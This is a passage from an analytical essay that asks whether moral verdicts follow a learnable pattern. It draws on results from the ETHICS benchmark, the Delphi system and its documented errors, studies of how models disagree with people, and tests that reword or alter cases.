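| RoBERTa-large | 90.4 / 63.4 | 68.0 / 44.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1 / 59.0 | 71.0 / 47.9 |

The averages look low partly because of the scoring. In the justice, deontology and virtue parts, a model gets credit only if it labels a whole group of related examples correctly. With four yes/no examples in a group, random guessing gets the whole group right one time in sixteen. ALBERT-xxlarge's 59.9 per cent on justice would correspond to about 88 per cent on single examples if its errors were independent, since 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60.

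BERT-base did no better than guessing on the hard commonsense examples, but this doesn't show that it had learned only surface cues. One of the two filtering models was a close relative of BERT, so the hard set consists largely of examples that BERT was likely to get wrong. Word averaging scores below guessing for a similar reason. Filtering also selects mislabelled examples as hard, and only the ordinary set went through the further check. GPT-3 is a fairer guide because it was not related to the filtering models, and it lost only seven points on the hard set.

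Still, some errors suggest that models rely on surface cues. BERT-base gave a 55 per cent probability that the narrator was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to get sterilised to improve the gene pool, but 46 per cent when the name was "Ruth".

### What recent models score

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues picked 100 examples from each part of ETHICS for *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), avoiding those that a model could settle by matching words or judging factual plausibility. Three new annotators labelled each one. The table gives the percentage of examples on which three commercial models matched the annotators' majority.

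| Model | Overall | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 82.0 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 85.0 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 91.9 | 84.0 |

These figures score each example separately, so they can't be compared with the launch averages. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, keeps the grouped scoring. GPT-4o scored above 90 per cent on commonsense and utilitarianism but only 44.5 per cent on virtue. Virtue traits are scored in groups of five, so 44.5 per cent corresponds to about 85 per cent on single traits, similar to the virtue scores above.

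Scores can also vary widely with language. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 out of 1 on one part of ETHICS in English but 0.13 in Hindi. On another part, it scored 0.87 in English and 0.93 in Hindi. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the 0.13 probably means the model answered in the wrong format or mixed up the labels.

These results don't suggest that "wrong" is harder for models than "more pleasant". In Machidon and colleagues' sample, models did about equally well on the two parts, since a difference of a few points means little on 100 examples. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), the moral part was much easier. A method for eliciting verdicts without human labels raised the small model Mistral-7B from 67 to 96 per cent on commonsense, but only from 49 to 60 per cent on utilitarianism. The comparison is rough,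 but defenders of shapelessness would have hoped for the opposite result. The 96 per cent also suggests that the model had already learned from its training text which acts people call wrong.

How much newer models can improve on 89 per cent depends on why annotators disagree. In Machidon and colleagues' study, two annotators gave the same label 88.1 per cent of the time. Two simple assumptions about why they disagree fit that figure.

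- **Every example has a clear answer, and annotators sometimes slip.** Each annotator is then right about 93.7 per cent of the time, because 0.937² + 0.063² ≈ 0.88. The majority of three is right about 98.8 per cent of the time, so a perfect model would score about 99.
- **People are unanimous on most examples and evenly split on the rest.** The evenly split ones must then make up 23.8 per cent of the collection. On those, no model can expect to match the majority more than half the time, so the best expected score is 88.1.

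The truth is probably between the two assumptions. If it is close to the second, the three models have already reached the maximum, and their remaining "errors" are not evidence of exceptions to a pattern.

Annotators and models also chose reasons from a list. In one example, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth "because I stole this car". All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across the deontology examples, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), while the three commercial models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0 per cent).

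Machidon and colleagues conclude that models and people can agree on labels but have different moral grounds for them. I think this is right, but people differ from each other nearly as much as they differ from models. For wrong acts in the commonsense part, the principles chosen by two annotators overlapped by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for an annotator and a model. A stated reason may also have little to do with how a model, or a person, reached the verdict. Still, quite different ways of classifying the cases can produce the same verdicts, so we can't tell from matching verdicts which pattern a model has learned.

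### Disputed cases

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases, so they avoided topics like mercy killing and dropped examples that annotators disagreed about. This makes sense for a test of basic competence, but it removes many of the cases that would test a pattern hardest. Kicking a dog is wrong on almost any account of wrongness, but accounts differ when considerations conflict, for example when keeping a promise would hurt someone, and people are more likely to disagree about those cases too.

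Selecting cases for consensus doesn't remove everything a particularist cares about, since people agree about plenty of exceptions, including the dog that has just had its walk. It also lets through some contested cases. When people are evenly split over a case, at least four of five annotators will still agree three times in eight, and the case may then enter the benchmark with a label that is due to chance.

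Whoever writes the scenario also selects facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers rely too much on prepackaged scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. A worker who describes a theft in two sentences has already decided which facts matter, and would mention Tsu's yellow shoelaces only if somebody had promised to wear them. The model never has to pick the relevant fact out of the thousands that are true of a real situation, and picking it out is a large part of what particularists think no rule can do.

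*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Reddit forum that supplied the long ETHICS stories, but keeps dilemmas on which readers disagreed. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts from readers, an average of 32 per dilemma. Only a fifth of the dilemmas had at least 90 per cent agreement among readers, so the 95 per cent rule in ETHICS would have excluded most of the dataset.

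The researchers asked each model for its verdict as many times as there were human verdicts, and compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. GPT models differed from readers by about 25 percentage points on average, Claude models by 28 or more, and a mixed panel of models by 22. The gap was small where readers nearly all agreed. Where readers were about evenly split, it rose to roughly 34 points for GPT models, which often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable". Chance alone would produce a gap of only about 10 points between two sets of 32 answers.

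Part of this gap comes from the procedure, because asking one model 32 times is not much like asking 32 people. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that repeated asking was among the worst ways to recover the spread of human ratings. Asking a model directly for the average and spread of people's ratings, or for the share of people who would choose each rating, generally worked better. GPT-5's estimates of how widely people's ratings would vary correlated with the actual variation at 0.53. The models of 2020 were much worse at this. Given one disputed and one clear ETHICS story, they were less certain about the disputed one only 56 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

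So a model can contain some information about how divided people are and still consistently give a single verdict. This is consistent with models having learned a pattern in human reactions. It doesn't rule out a descriptive pattern, since people might disagree most about acts near the boundary of a rule.

Russo and colleagues also sorted the values that people and models mentioned in their reasons into 60 types. The ten most common accounted for 81.6 per cent of mentions by models but 35.2 per cent of mentions by people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent for models and 5.5 per cent for people. Nine of the top ten values were the same on both lists, so the lists differ mostly in how concentrated the mentions are. Some of that difference is expected when comparing one model with many people. But a learner that relied on a few common considerations would also behave this way, agreeing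 with people on easy cases and disagreeing when less common considerations decide the matter.

### Correlation with average ratings

Some researchers have people rate acts on a scale, rather than sort them into right and wrong, and then compare the average ratings with a model's. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), using 464 scenarios ranging from stealing a parking space to saving someone from an oncoming car. On a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), the correlation was r = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

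The article suggests that moral judgments may be easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few structural features of a scenario: an intentional agent, damage and a vulnerable victim. That would be a descriptive pattern, but the correlation doesn't test for it. Among the exceptions, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The article notes that two moral considerations conflict in both cases.

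A high correlation is also easier to get than it sounds. Suppose people give four acts average ratings of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a model gives them −1, 0, 1 and 2. The correlation divides the sum of the products of the deviations from each mean by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

r = (4.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 4.5) / √(20 × 5) = 10/10 = 1

The correlation is perfect because every model rating is half the human rating plus 0.5. Yet the model is off by one point on average. It rates one act as neutral that people consider somewhat wrong, and it rates the worst of the four acts as only mildly wrong.

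A second example is more worrying for anyone who wants to infer a detailed pattern. Suppose people rate six acts −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and a model rates every bad act −3 and every good act 3. The model's ratings don't distinguish minor wrongs from grave ones, but r is still about 0.96. When a collection contains both rescues and assaults, most of the variation in ratings lies between good acts and bad ones, and a model can capture all of that variation just by separating the two groups.

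Matthew Grizzard and colleagues made this criticism with data, which Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises. They compared two models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while people's averages took 57 different values. Comparing these counts is a little unfair, because an average over hundreds of people can take many values even if each person chooses from a few whole numbers. But the models did give identical scores to situations that people rated very differently.

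The error can also depend on the kind of act. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models ranked short moral stories roughly as people did, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Rescaling all the ratings in the same way would not correct both errors. This slant might come from whose writing is in the training text or from the developers' later training, and in either case we would learn little from it about what wrong acts have in common.

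More recent models can still correlate closely with people's moral ratings without matching them closely. In their 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people's average ratings, 0.97, but Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model, came closer to the averages. Its mean squared error was 0.57, against 1.00 for GPT-5, so its typical error was about three quarters of a point and GPT-5's was about one point. Two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points on average, so both models were further from people's ratings than the two halves were from each other.

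### Test items in the training text

ETHICS has been online since 2020, and the Reddit stories and their readers' verdicts were online earlier. A model that has read a test case and its answer may just repeat the answer, and a score that depends on memorised verdicts does not support the argument from learnability. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) lists memorisation as a threat to moral benchmarks generally, along with models approaching the maximum scores. *MoReBench* (2025), a newer benchmark of moral reasoning, keeps some of its scenarios private to guard against memorisation.

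Russo and colleagues used only posts from the second half of 2024, after the GPT models' training data ended. They also had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language, then asked it three times whether the result seemed to come from the forum. They kept only the 7.2 per cent of posts for which it never answered yes. The date restriction is the stronger safeguard, since a text can influence a model's output even when the model can't identify its source.

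The 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues offers a more direct check, because half of its 144 scenarios were old and half were new. Correlations ranged from 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and from 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The average error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that could easily be chance. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder et al., 2025) found a much weaker correlation on 30 reworded scenarios, but some of those, including one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, probably confused people too.

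Memorised test items therefore seem to explain little of these models' success with average ratings. However, the new scenarios only varied old ones in familiar ways, such as how much harm an act caused and whether the agent intended it, so the models could still be relying on many separate resemblances to familiar cases.

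## Delphi and the limits of training on crowd verdicts

Benchmarks test what a model has already learned about morality, mostly from ordinary text. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle instead trained a system, Delphi, directly on about 1.7 million examples of moral judgments from crowdworkers, and released it in October 2021. If moral verdicts follow a pattern that a model can learn from examples, training on this many should be enough to learn it. Delphi did well on new cases similar to its training data, but it made mistakes that people rarely make.

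### How Delphi learned from crowdworkers

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from five existing datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

| Source | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Stories in which a character follows or breaks a norm | 144,000 |
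| Scruples | Pairs of acts, compared for how acceptable they are | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts, labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short cases from the commonsense part | 20,948 |

These totals overstate how many separate acts people judged, because the same act appears in several forms. In the Moral Stories portion, an act can be phrased as a statement or a question, and presented alone, with the character's situation, or with both the situation and the intention. That makes six versions, so the 144,000 examples probably cover about 24,000 acts. Nearly half a million other examples come from rules of thumb like "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Software reversed the judgment in each rule, changing "kind" to "rude" in this case. Delphi learned to agree with the original and disagree with the reversal.

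The researchers built Delphi by fine-tuning UNICORN on the Norm Bank. UNICORN is a version of Google's T5 model with 11 billion weights and extra training on everyday common sense. A user can enter an act, a question or a moral claim. For an act, Delphi outputs one of three labels (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a claim, it outputs agreement or disagreement, also with a phrase.

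Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a descriptive model, meaning that it predicts what people judge and makes no claim about what is right. A model can be descriptive in this sense whether or not the judgments follow a pattern that can be stated in non-moral words. They took the idea from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could collect many people's judgments on many cases, look for common patterns, and formulate them as general principles. Delphi leaves out the last step. Whatever it learned exists only as weights, so its success can't show that anybody could state the principles.

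### What Delphi's accuracy measures

The preprint reports that Delphi was right 92.8 per cent of the time on unseen Norm Bank examples, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 with no training on Norm Bank. These figures measure different things, because Delphi's is the average of two tests in which crowdworkers judged whether its phrases were plausible, while GPT-3's is the average of two classification scores. The table compares only classification scores.

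| Model | Acts: bad or not bad (%) | Claims: agree or disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 93.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples in its prompt | 68.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-3 with no examples | 52.3 | 68.1 |
| Always choosing the commonest label | 66.1 | 50.0 |

Delphi has a real advantage, but its accuracy in judging acts depends on how finely we divide the labels. Its accuracy fell to 80.4 per cent when Delphi had to classify acts as good, discretionary or bad.

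In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues added newer models to the comparison. Without examples, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4 per cent and GPT-4 scored 79.5. They conclude that scale and general-purpose alignment are not enough for a model to predict human moral judgment fully. Part of the gap may instead come from what the Norm Bank counts as bad.

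That label covers much more than wrongness. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) points out that Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral verdict. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır gave Delphi 16 stories about people doing something odd but not immoral, such as covering a Caesar salad in ketchup. Delphi labelled 11 of them wrong. A model that treated the ketchup as harmless would lose points when scored against such labels. The 2025 article defends the broad scope by citing psychologists who find no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms.

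Whichever side is right about that distinction, Delphi's accuracy is poor evidence that morality is unified. Cruel, rude, dangerous and unhealthy acts have little in common except that people advise against them, yet Delphi learned to tell them from other acts more than nine times in ten. A trainee jeweller can likewise learn to recognise jade, although the name covers two different minerals. Delphi learned either a disjunctive property, such as being cruel or rude or dangerous or unhealthy, or what people disapprove of.

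Transfer to other tasks is a better test. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi, UNICORN and the original T5 on just 100 examples from each part of ETHICS. These are the percentages on the ordinary test sets.

| Model | Justice | Deontology | Virtue | Utilitarianism | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 55.6 | 49.6 | 29.5 | 84.9 | 81.0 |
| UNICORN | 47.6 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 80.3 | 72.8 |
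| T5-11B | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.6 | 82.8 | 69.9 |

Delphi's training data already included short cases from the commonsense part, so that column is not a clean test. The deontology scores are more informative. If errors are independent, the grouped scores correspond to about 84 per cent on single examples for Delphi, 71 for UNICORN and 64 for T5. Learning verdicts on acts therefore helped Delphi with the different task of judging whether an excuse is reasonable. On the utilitarianism part, where the labels show only which situation is more pleasant, Delphi beat T5 by two points. These results count somewhat against the view that Delphi relies only on similarities to particular training cases, but both datasets describe everyday American life, and many of the excuses may resemble cases in the Norm Bank.

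### Learning how context changes a verdict

A particularist would want to know whether Delphi learned how circumstances change a verdict or only which acts are usually bad. To test this, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. For instance, mowing the lawn late at night is rude, but not if you live in the middle of nowhere. Delphi was right on 88.7 per cent of the situations, compared with 75.4 per cent for GPT-3 at its best. According to the 2025 article, each added detail moved Delphi's output in the same direction as people's judgments. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement was 74.5 per cent. The developers chose these cases themselves, so Delphi may do better on them than on cases a random user would submit.

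To remove context from the training data, the researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model only on acts described without words like "while" or "after", about 7 per cent of the collection. It scored 87.1 per cent on the full test set, while a model trained on a mixed sample only a seventh as large scored 89.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues rightly emphasise that complex examples are worth more than simple ones, but the small gap between the scores is just as striking. Most of the test acts came with some context, and the model fine-tuned on bare acts still labelled most of them correctly.

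That result has two mundane explanations. First, many details don't change the verdict, so ignoring them doesn't reduce accuracy. Second, T5 was trained on a great deal of text about emergencies and excuses before it was trained on any labels. Neither explanation requires the model to have learned a general rule about when reasons stop counting.

### What Delphi's mistakes show about generalisation

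Delphi's output for "performing genocide" was "wrong", but it changed to "okay" when the researchers added "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues attribute such errors to harmless phrases that usually accompany good acts. The genocide error can't show that morality lacks structure, because hardly any moral rule is simpler or more widely accepted than the rule that creating jobs does not justify genocide.

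The error came partly from the data. Crowdworkers wrote mainly about roommates, phone calls and weddings, and the 2025 article acknowledges that the Norm Bank has too few cases that weigh grave harms against benefits. Such a gap could produce the error in a model that adds up scores. Suppose the model gives killing a bear −2, genocide −3, and saving a child or creating jobs +4 each. Killing a bear to save a child then totals +2, which counts as acceptable, but genocide that creates jobs totals +1, which also counts as acceptable. Changing genocide to −100 would correct the mistake. So a model can make this error even where fixed weights would give the right verdict, if it has seen too few cases to learn how large the weights should be.

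Another of Delphi's errors has a different source, its reliance on surface cues. Its verdict on torturing a cat "in secret" was "cruel", but its verdict on torturing a cat "if others don't see it" was "okay". The two descriptions mean nearly the same thing, so no sensible weighting of the facts could explain the different verdicts.

For the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues built a second system that combines Delphi with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing, causing pain and deceiving. The system breaks an act into parts, rewords it, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It also applies the rules, using another model's predictions of the act's consequences. An algorithm then finds the verdicts that conflict, discards as few as it can, and takes a majority vote among the rest. This raised accuracy by 3.7 points on difficult, morally serious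 questions from Delphi's users and lowered it by 2.0 points on the everyday cases in the Norm Bank. So a short list of mostly non-moral conditions corrected some errors that training on 1.7 million examples had not prevented. This weakly suggests that serious wrongs follow a simpler pattern than bad manners do, but the gain is too small to establish it.

Current models probably handle added phrases better than Delphi did. The commercial models that Machidon and colleagues tested did well on the excuses in ETHICS. Those excuses are about everyday duties, though, so the result is only indirect evidence about the example of genocide and jobs. Later experiments that reword or alter cases test this weakness more directly.

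#### Numbers

The New York Times reported in November 2021 on a psychologist who asked Delphi about killing one person to save others. Delphi classed the killing as acceptable if it saved 100 people but not if it saved 101. Jiang and colleagues found a milder inconsistency in its verdicts on practising drums, which were "okay" for noon and 12:15 but "rude" for 12:30.

People with different moral theories disagree about whether to kill one person to save a hundred, but they agree that if saving n people justifies the killing, saving n + 1 in an otherwise identical case does too. Someone who thinks that only the total number of deaths matters accepts this, and so does someone who never allows the killing. Delphi violated this shared constraint, so the fault lies with the model. Training it on more verdicts would be an inefficient remedy, because a learner that doesn't represent the order of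 the numbers has to learn each number separately. Today's models are much better with numbers than T5 was, so this error is weak evidence about them.

Some of Delphi's other inconsistencies resemble human ones. Fraser and colleagues asked it about a runaway streetcar that will kill five workers. Delphi's output was "it's ok" for pulling a switch that diverts the streetcar towards one man, but "it's not ok" for pushing a large man off a bridge to stop it. People also find pushing less acceptable, so a system that predicts their verdicts should reproduce the distinction, whether or not it is justified.

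#### Culture and social bias

Delphi labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France, "rude" in Vietnam and "okay" in Qatar. Jiang and colleagues count the Qatar label as an error. Delphi also treated eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. The annotators whose backgrounds are known were mostly educated white Americans. These mistakes suggest that Delphi lacked facts about local customs and do not show that politeness has no pattern. Even with a general rule such as "respect local table manners", nobody can apply it without knowing the manners.

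Cultural differences are harder to handle when people know the same facts and still disagree about what is right. A single label then leaves out part of what the learner is supposed to predict. Current models still have related weaknesses. *One Model, Many Morals* reports large differences between their English and Hindi scores, though some of those differences may arise because the models misunderstood the instructions.

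To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every failure to affirm a right as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3 per cent of the sentences, or about 105. The rate was 6.1 per cent for groups defined by social class or wealth, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation.

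Many of these errors may come from ambiguous wording. "Have the right" can describe the law or the world as it is, and Delphi's errors fell to about 15 when the sentences said "should have the right". Errors remained in sentences about homeless people and people from North Korea, among others. The researchers then collected corrections to Delphi's answers to 78,131 user questions, many of them about race, gender and other identities. A new version trained on these corrections made about half as many errors on the original wording, with the same accuracy on the Norm Bank. We would expect these results if the training data had gaps, but collecting more verdicts would not help if the annotators shared a prejudice.

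### Whose morality Delphi predicts

To test whether Delphi had learned any consistent principles, Fraser and colleagues adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook. They usually wrote several versions of each item to reduce the effect of wording. For example, they asked Delphi both whether a socially acceptable act can be wrong and whether social acceptance matters to moral judgment.

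Delphi's answers gave most weight to personal autonomy, ahead of religious and community concerns. On the questionnaire based on Moral Foundations Theory, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. Delphi agreed with every statement in favour of treating everyone's welfare equally and with none in favour of harming some people for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that these answers resemble the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kind of people who probably supplied most of the labels.

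This supports the view that Delphi learned a pattern in human reactions, but the evidence is circumstantial. The politics of most of the annotators are unknown, and Fraser and colleagues infer them from studies of similar workers. A direct test would be to train the same model on labels from conservative or older annotators and check whether its profile changed to match.

The questionnaires also posed problems. Delphi agreed with all the concrete statements on the moral foundations questionnaire, so the researchers had to measure how consistently it rejected mild opposites of those statements. One opposite was "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history", and rejecting it counted towards loyalty. Delphi's low loyalty score may therefore partly reflect how it handles the word "sometimes". It also rejected both the claim that following tradition can never be wrong and the claim that it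 may be wrong, though the two claims cannot both be false.

The profile did not always predict Delphi's verdicts either. People whose morality centres on autonomy and harm tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Delphi called all five such acts wrong. It seems to have learned some regularities that match a recognisable outlook, but also many separate verdicts that do not follow from that outlook.

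### Whether averaged verdicts can be a moral standard

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project, not just to Delphi's mistakes. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. We can check an ox's weight, but in their view morality is not an empirical question of that kind. Majorities have approved of slavery and condemned homosexuality, and anti-Roma views are still common in parts of Europe. A model that learned from such majorities would reproduce their views as its verdicts. Talat and colleagues argue that, at best, it can imitate a particular population at a particular time.

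Jiang and colleagues reply in a revised version of the preprint that their method does not depend on whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, averaging many judgments might bring us closer to them, as it does when people guess the number of marbles in a jar. If they don't, the judgments are still what people use to construct a morality.

The marbles comparison assumes that people don't share a bias, which is doubtful in ethics. If 101 people judge a case independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is 40 per cent, because they share a prejudice, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Adding annotators makes the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second, and we can't tell from the labels alone which case we are in. Jiang and colleagues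 accept that crowds share prejudices, so they think we must also use principles to correct the verdicts.

Another difficulty is that even a clean pattern in majority labels might come from the voting procedure rather than from anyone's morality. Suppose one annotator calls an act wrong exactly when it harms someone, another exactly when it deceives someone, and a third exactly when it breaks a promise. The majority will call an act wrong when it has at least two of these features. A model could learn this rule perfectly, though none of the three annotators accepts it.

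Talat and colleagues also deny that Delphi merely predicts. They argue that a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that outputs moral judgments is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. They add that conflicting opinions are normal in a survey but cannot all belong to one moral standard. They also worry about accountability, because the crowdworkers don't control what the system does with their answers and the system can't be held responsible.

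In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports people's moral opinions without endorsing them. They add that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards principles that don't conflict. The second reply is partly convincing, though Delphi itself doesn't develop such principles, as its developers admit. The comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey reports what share of people in a country hold a view, whereas Delphi's output is "it's wrong", with no mention of who thinks so or how many disagree. Fraser and colleagues give the example of abortion. A survey would have reported divided opinion, but according to press reports, an early version of Delphi called abortion murder and a later one called it acceptable.

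None of this shows whether moral verdicts have a descriptive structure, because mistaken verdicts can follow a pattern as easily as correct ones. Even a rule that predicted the Norm Bank's verdicts perfectly would only describe how its annotators judge acts. Someone would still have to argue that the acts the rule labels wrong are actually wrong.

### Getting moral verdicts without human labels

Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's poor scores that language models learn only minimal moral knowledge from ordinary text and need explicit moral teaching, but some of their own results suggest otherwise. Putting thirty examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's average classification score from about 60 to 76 per cent. The 2025 article reports that a model trained on a thousandth of the Norm Bank, roughly 1,400 examples, reached 86.9 per cent. Training on a thousand times as many examples added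 only about six points.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* goes further. The method behind Mistral-7B's large gain on commonsense morality is called Internal Coherence Maximization, and it uses no human labels. The algorithm starts with a few cases that have random labels, then repeatedly adds cases and revises labels, looking for a set with a high score:

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled cases) − number of contradictions

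Here xᵢ is a case and yᵢ is its current label. P is the probability that a base model assigns to that label given all the other cases and their labels, and α sets how much this probability counts relative to avoiding contradictions. Two labels contradict each other if they break a consistency rule supplied by the experimenter, for example by marking both a claim and its opposite as true. Suppose the current labels make theft, fraud and betrayal wrong and returning a lost wallet acceptable. The model can predict each label fairly easily from the others, so the set scores well. If the labels were random, the model would predict them poorly and the score would be low.

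Models fine-tuned on the labels that the algorithm found did as well as or better than models fine-tuned on human labels. The method also reduced errors on a test of social bias by more than half, whereas chatbots made about as many of these errors as their base models.

Most of the moral information must therefore come from the base model's training text. Human labels seem mainly to indicate which distinction the experimenter means, and coherence can often pick out the same one. So Delphi's 1.7 million examples are not the limited set of cases that the argument from learnability requires.

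The success of the coherence method is also modest evidence against the view that morality is a list of unrelated verdicts. The method maximises how well verdicts predict one another, which would not have helped if knowing some verdicts gave the model no information about others. But a base model may remember some of the answers from its training text. Even without memorisation, coherence does not show whether the pattern is in the acts or in people's reactions to them. In a model trained only on the writings of a slave-owning society, the most coherent set of verdicts might well include the verdict that slavery is acceptable.

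## Tests on unfamiliar, reworded and altered cases

Comparing Delphi's conflicting verdicts on torturing a cat reveals more than either verdict does alone. Researchers have since made such comparisons systematically by changing something in a case and checking whether the verdict changes. A learner that has grasped what makes acts wrong should change its verdict when a morally relevant fact changes, but not when only the wording or an irrelevant detail changes.

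### One story in four versions

Suppose Nadia rides her neighbour's bicycle to work. We can vary whether he agreed to this, and separately how we tell the story.

| | He agreed | He refused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | Nadia took her neighbour's bicycle to work. He had told her she could. *Acceptable* | Nadia took her neighbour's bicycle to work. He had told her she couldn't. *Wrong* |
| New wording, with rain | It was raining, so Nadia cycled to the office on the red bike from next door, with its owner's permission. *Acceptable* | It was raining, so Nadia cycled to the office on the red bike from next door, against its owner's wishes. *Wrong* |

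A learner makes a *missed change* if it gives the same verdict to the two stories in the same row, and a *false change* if it gives different verdicts to the two stories in the same column. Let M be the share of rows with a missed change and F the share of columns with a false change. A simple overall score is 1 − M − F.

| Learner | F | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the owner's permission | 0 | 0 | 1 |
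| Calls everything acceptable | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Calls every story with rain in it wrong | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Most studies measure either how often a learner changes its verdict when it shouldn't or how often it fails to change it when it should, but not both. Either measure alone can be misleading, because a learner that calls everything acceptable never makes the first error, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit never makes the second.

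A language model can give different verdicts on the same text because its output is usually sampled partly at random. If it outputs the verdict "wrong" with probability p, two runs on the same story disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 per cent for p = 0.9. Changes in verdict after a rewording that keeps the moral content the same count against a model only if they are more frequent than this.

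Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant. A particularist will point out that the rain matters if the neighbour lends his bicycle only on dry days. But deciding this requires a judgment about this one story and no general principle, so particularists and their opponents can both accept the test. If a model passed, that would be good evidence that it does not rely on surface cues, but not that it has learned more than a pattern in people's reactions.

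### From tweets to Reddit and back

Moving a learner to a new source of text is a cruder test, because topic, style and format all change at once. The hard test set in ETHICS comes from the same collection as the training data, so it doesn't test this. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) used about 35,000 tweets on topics such as the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy, and about 18,000 Reddit comments on politics and everyday moral life. Annotators had marked which of five moral foundations each post expressed. The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, on one collection and tested it on the other.

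The table shows the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random post that expresses the foundation than to a random post that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Foundation | Tested on tweets: trained on tweets / Reddit | Tested on Reddit: trained on Reddit / tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.82 |
| Fairness | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.78 |
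| Authority | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.80 |

On average, the classifier kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing when moved to tweets and more than three quarters when moved to Reddit, so it had learned more than the quirks of one platform. But people who appeal to loyalty tend to use words like "traitor" on both platforms, and recognising such an appeal is a different skill from judging whether an act is disloyal. It is also hard to say whether the losses are large without a comparison, such as a classifier for anger or sarcasm trained and tested on the same posts.

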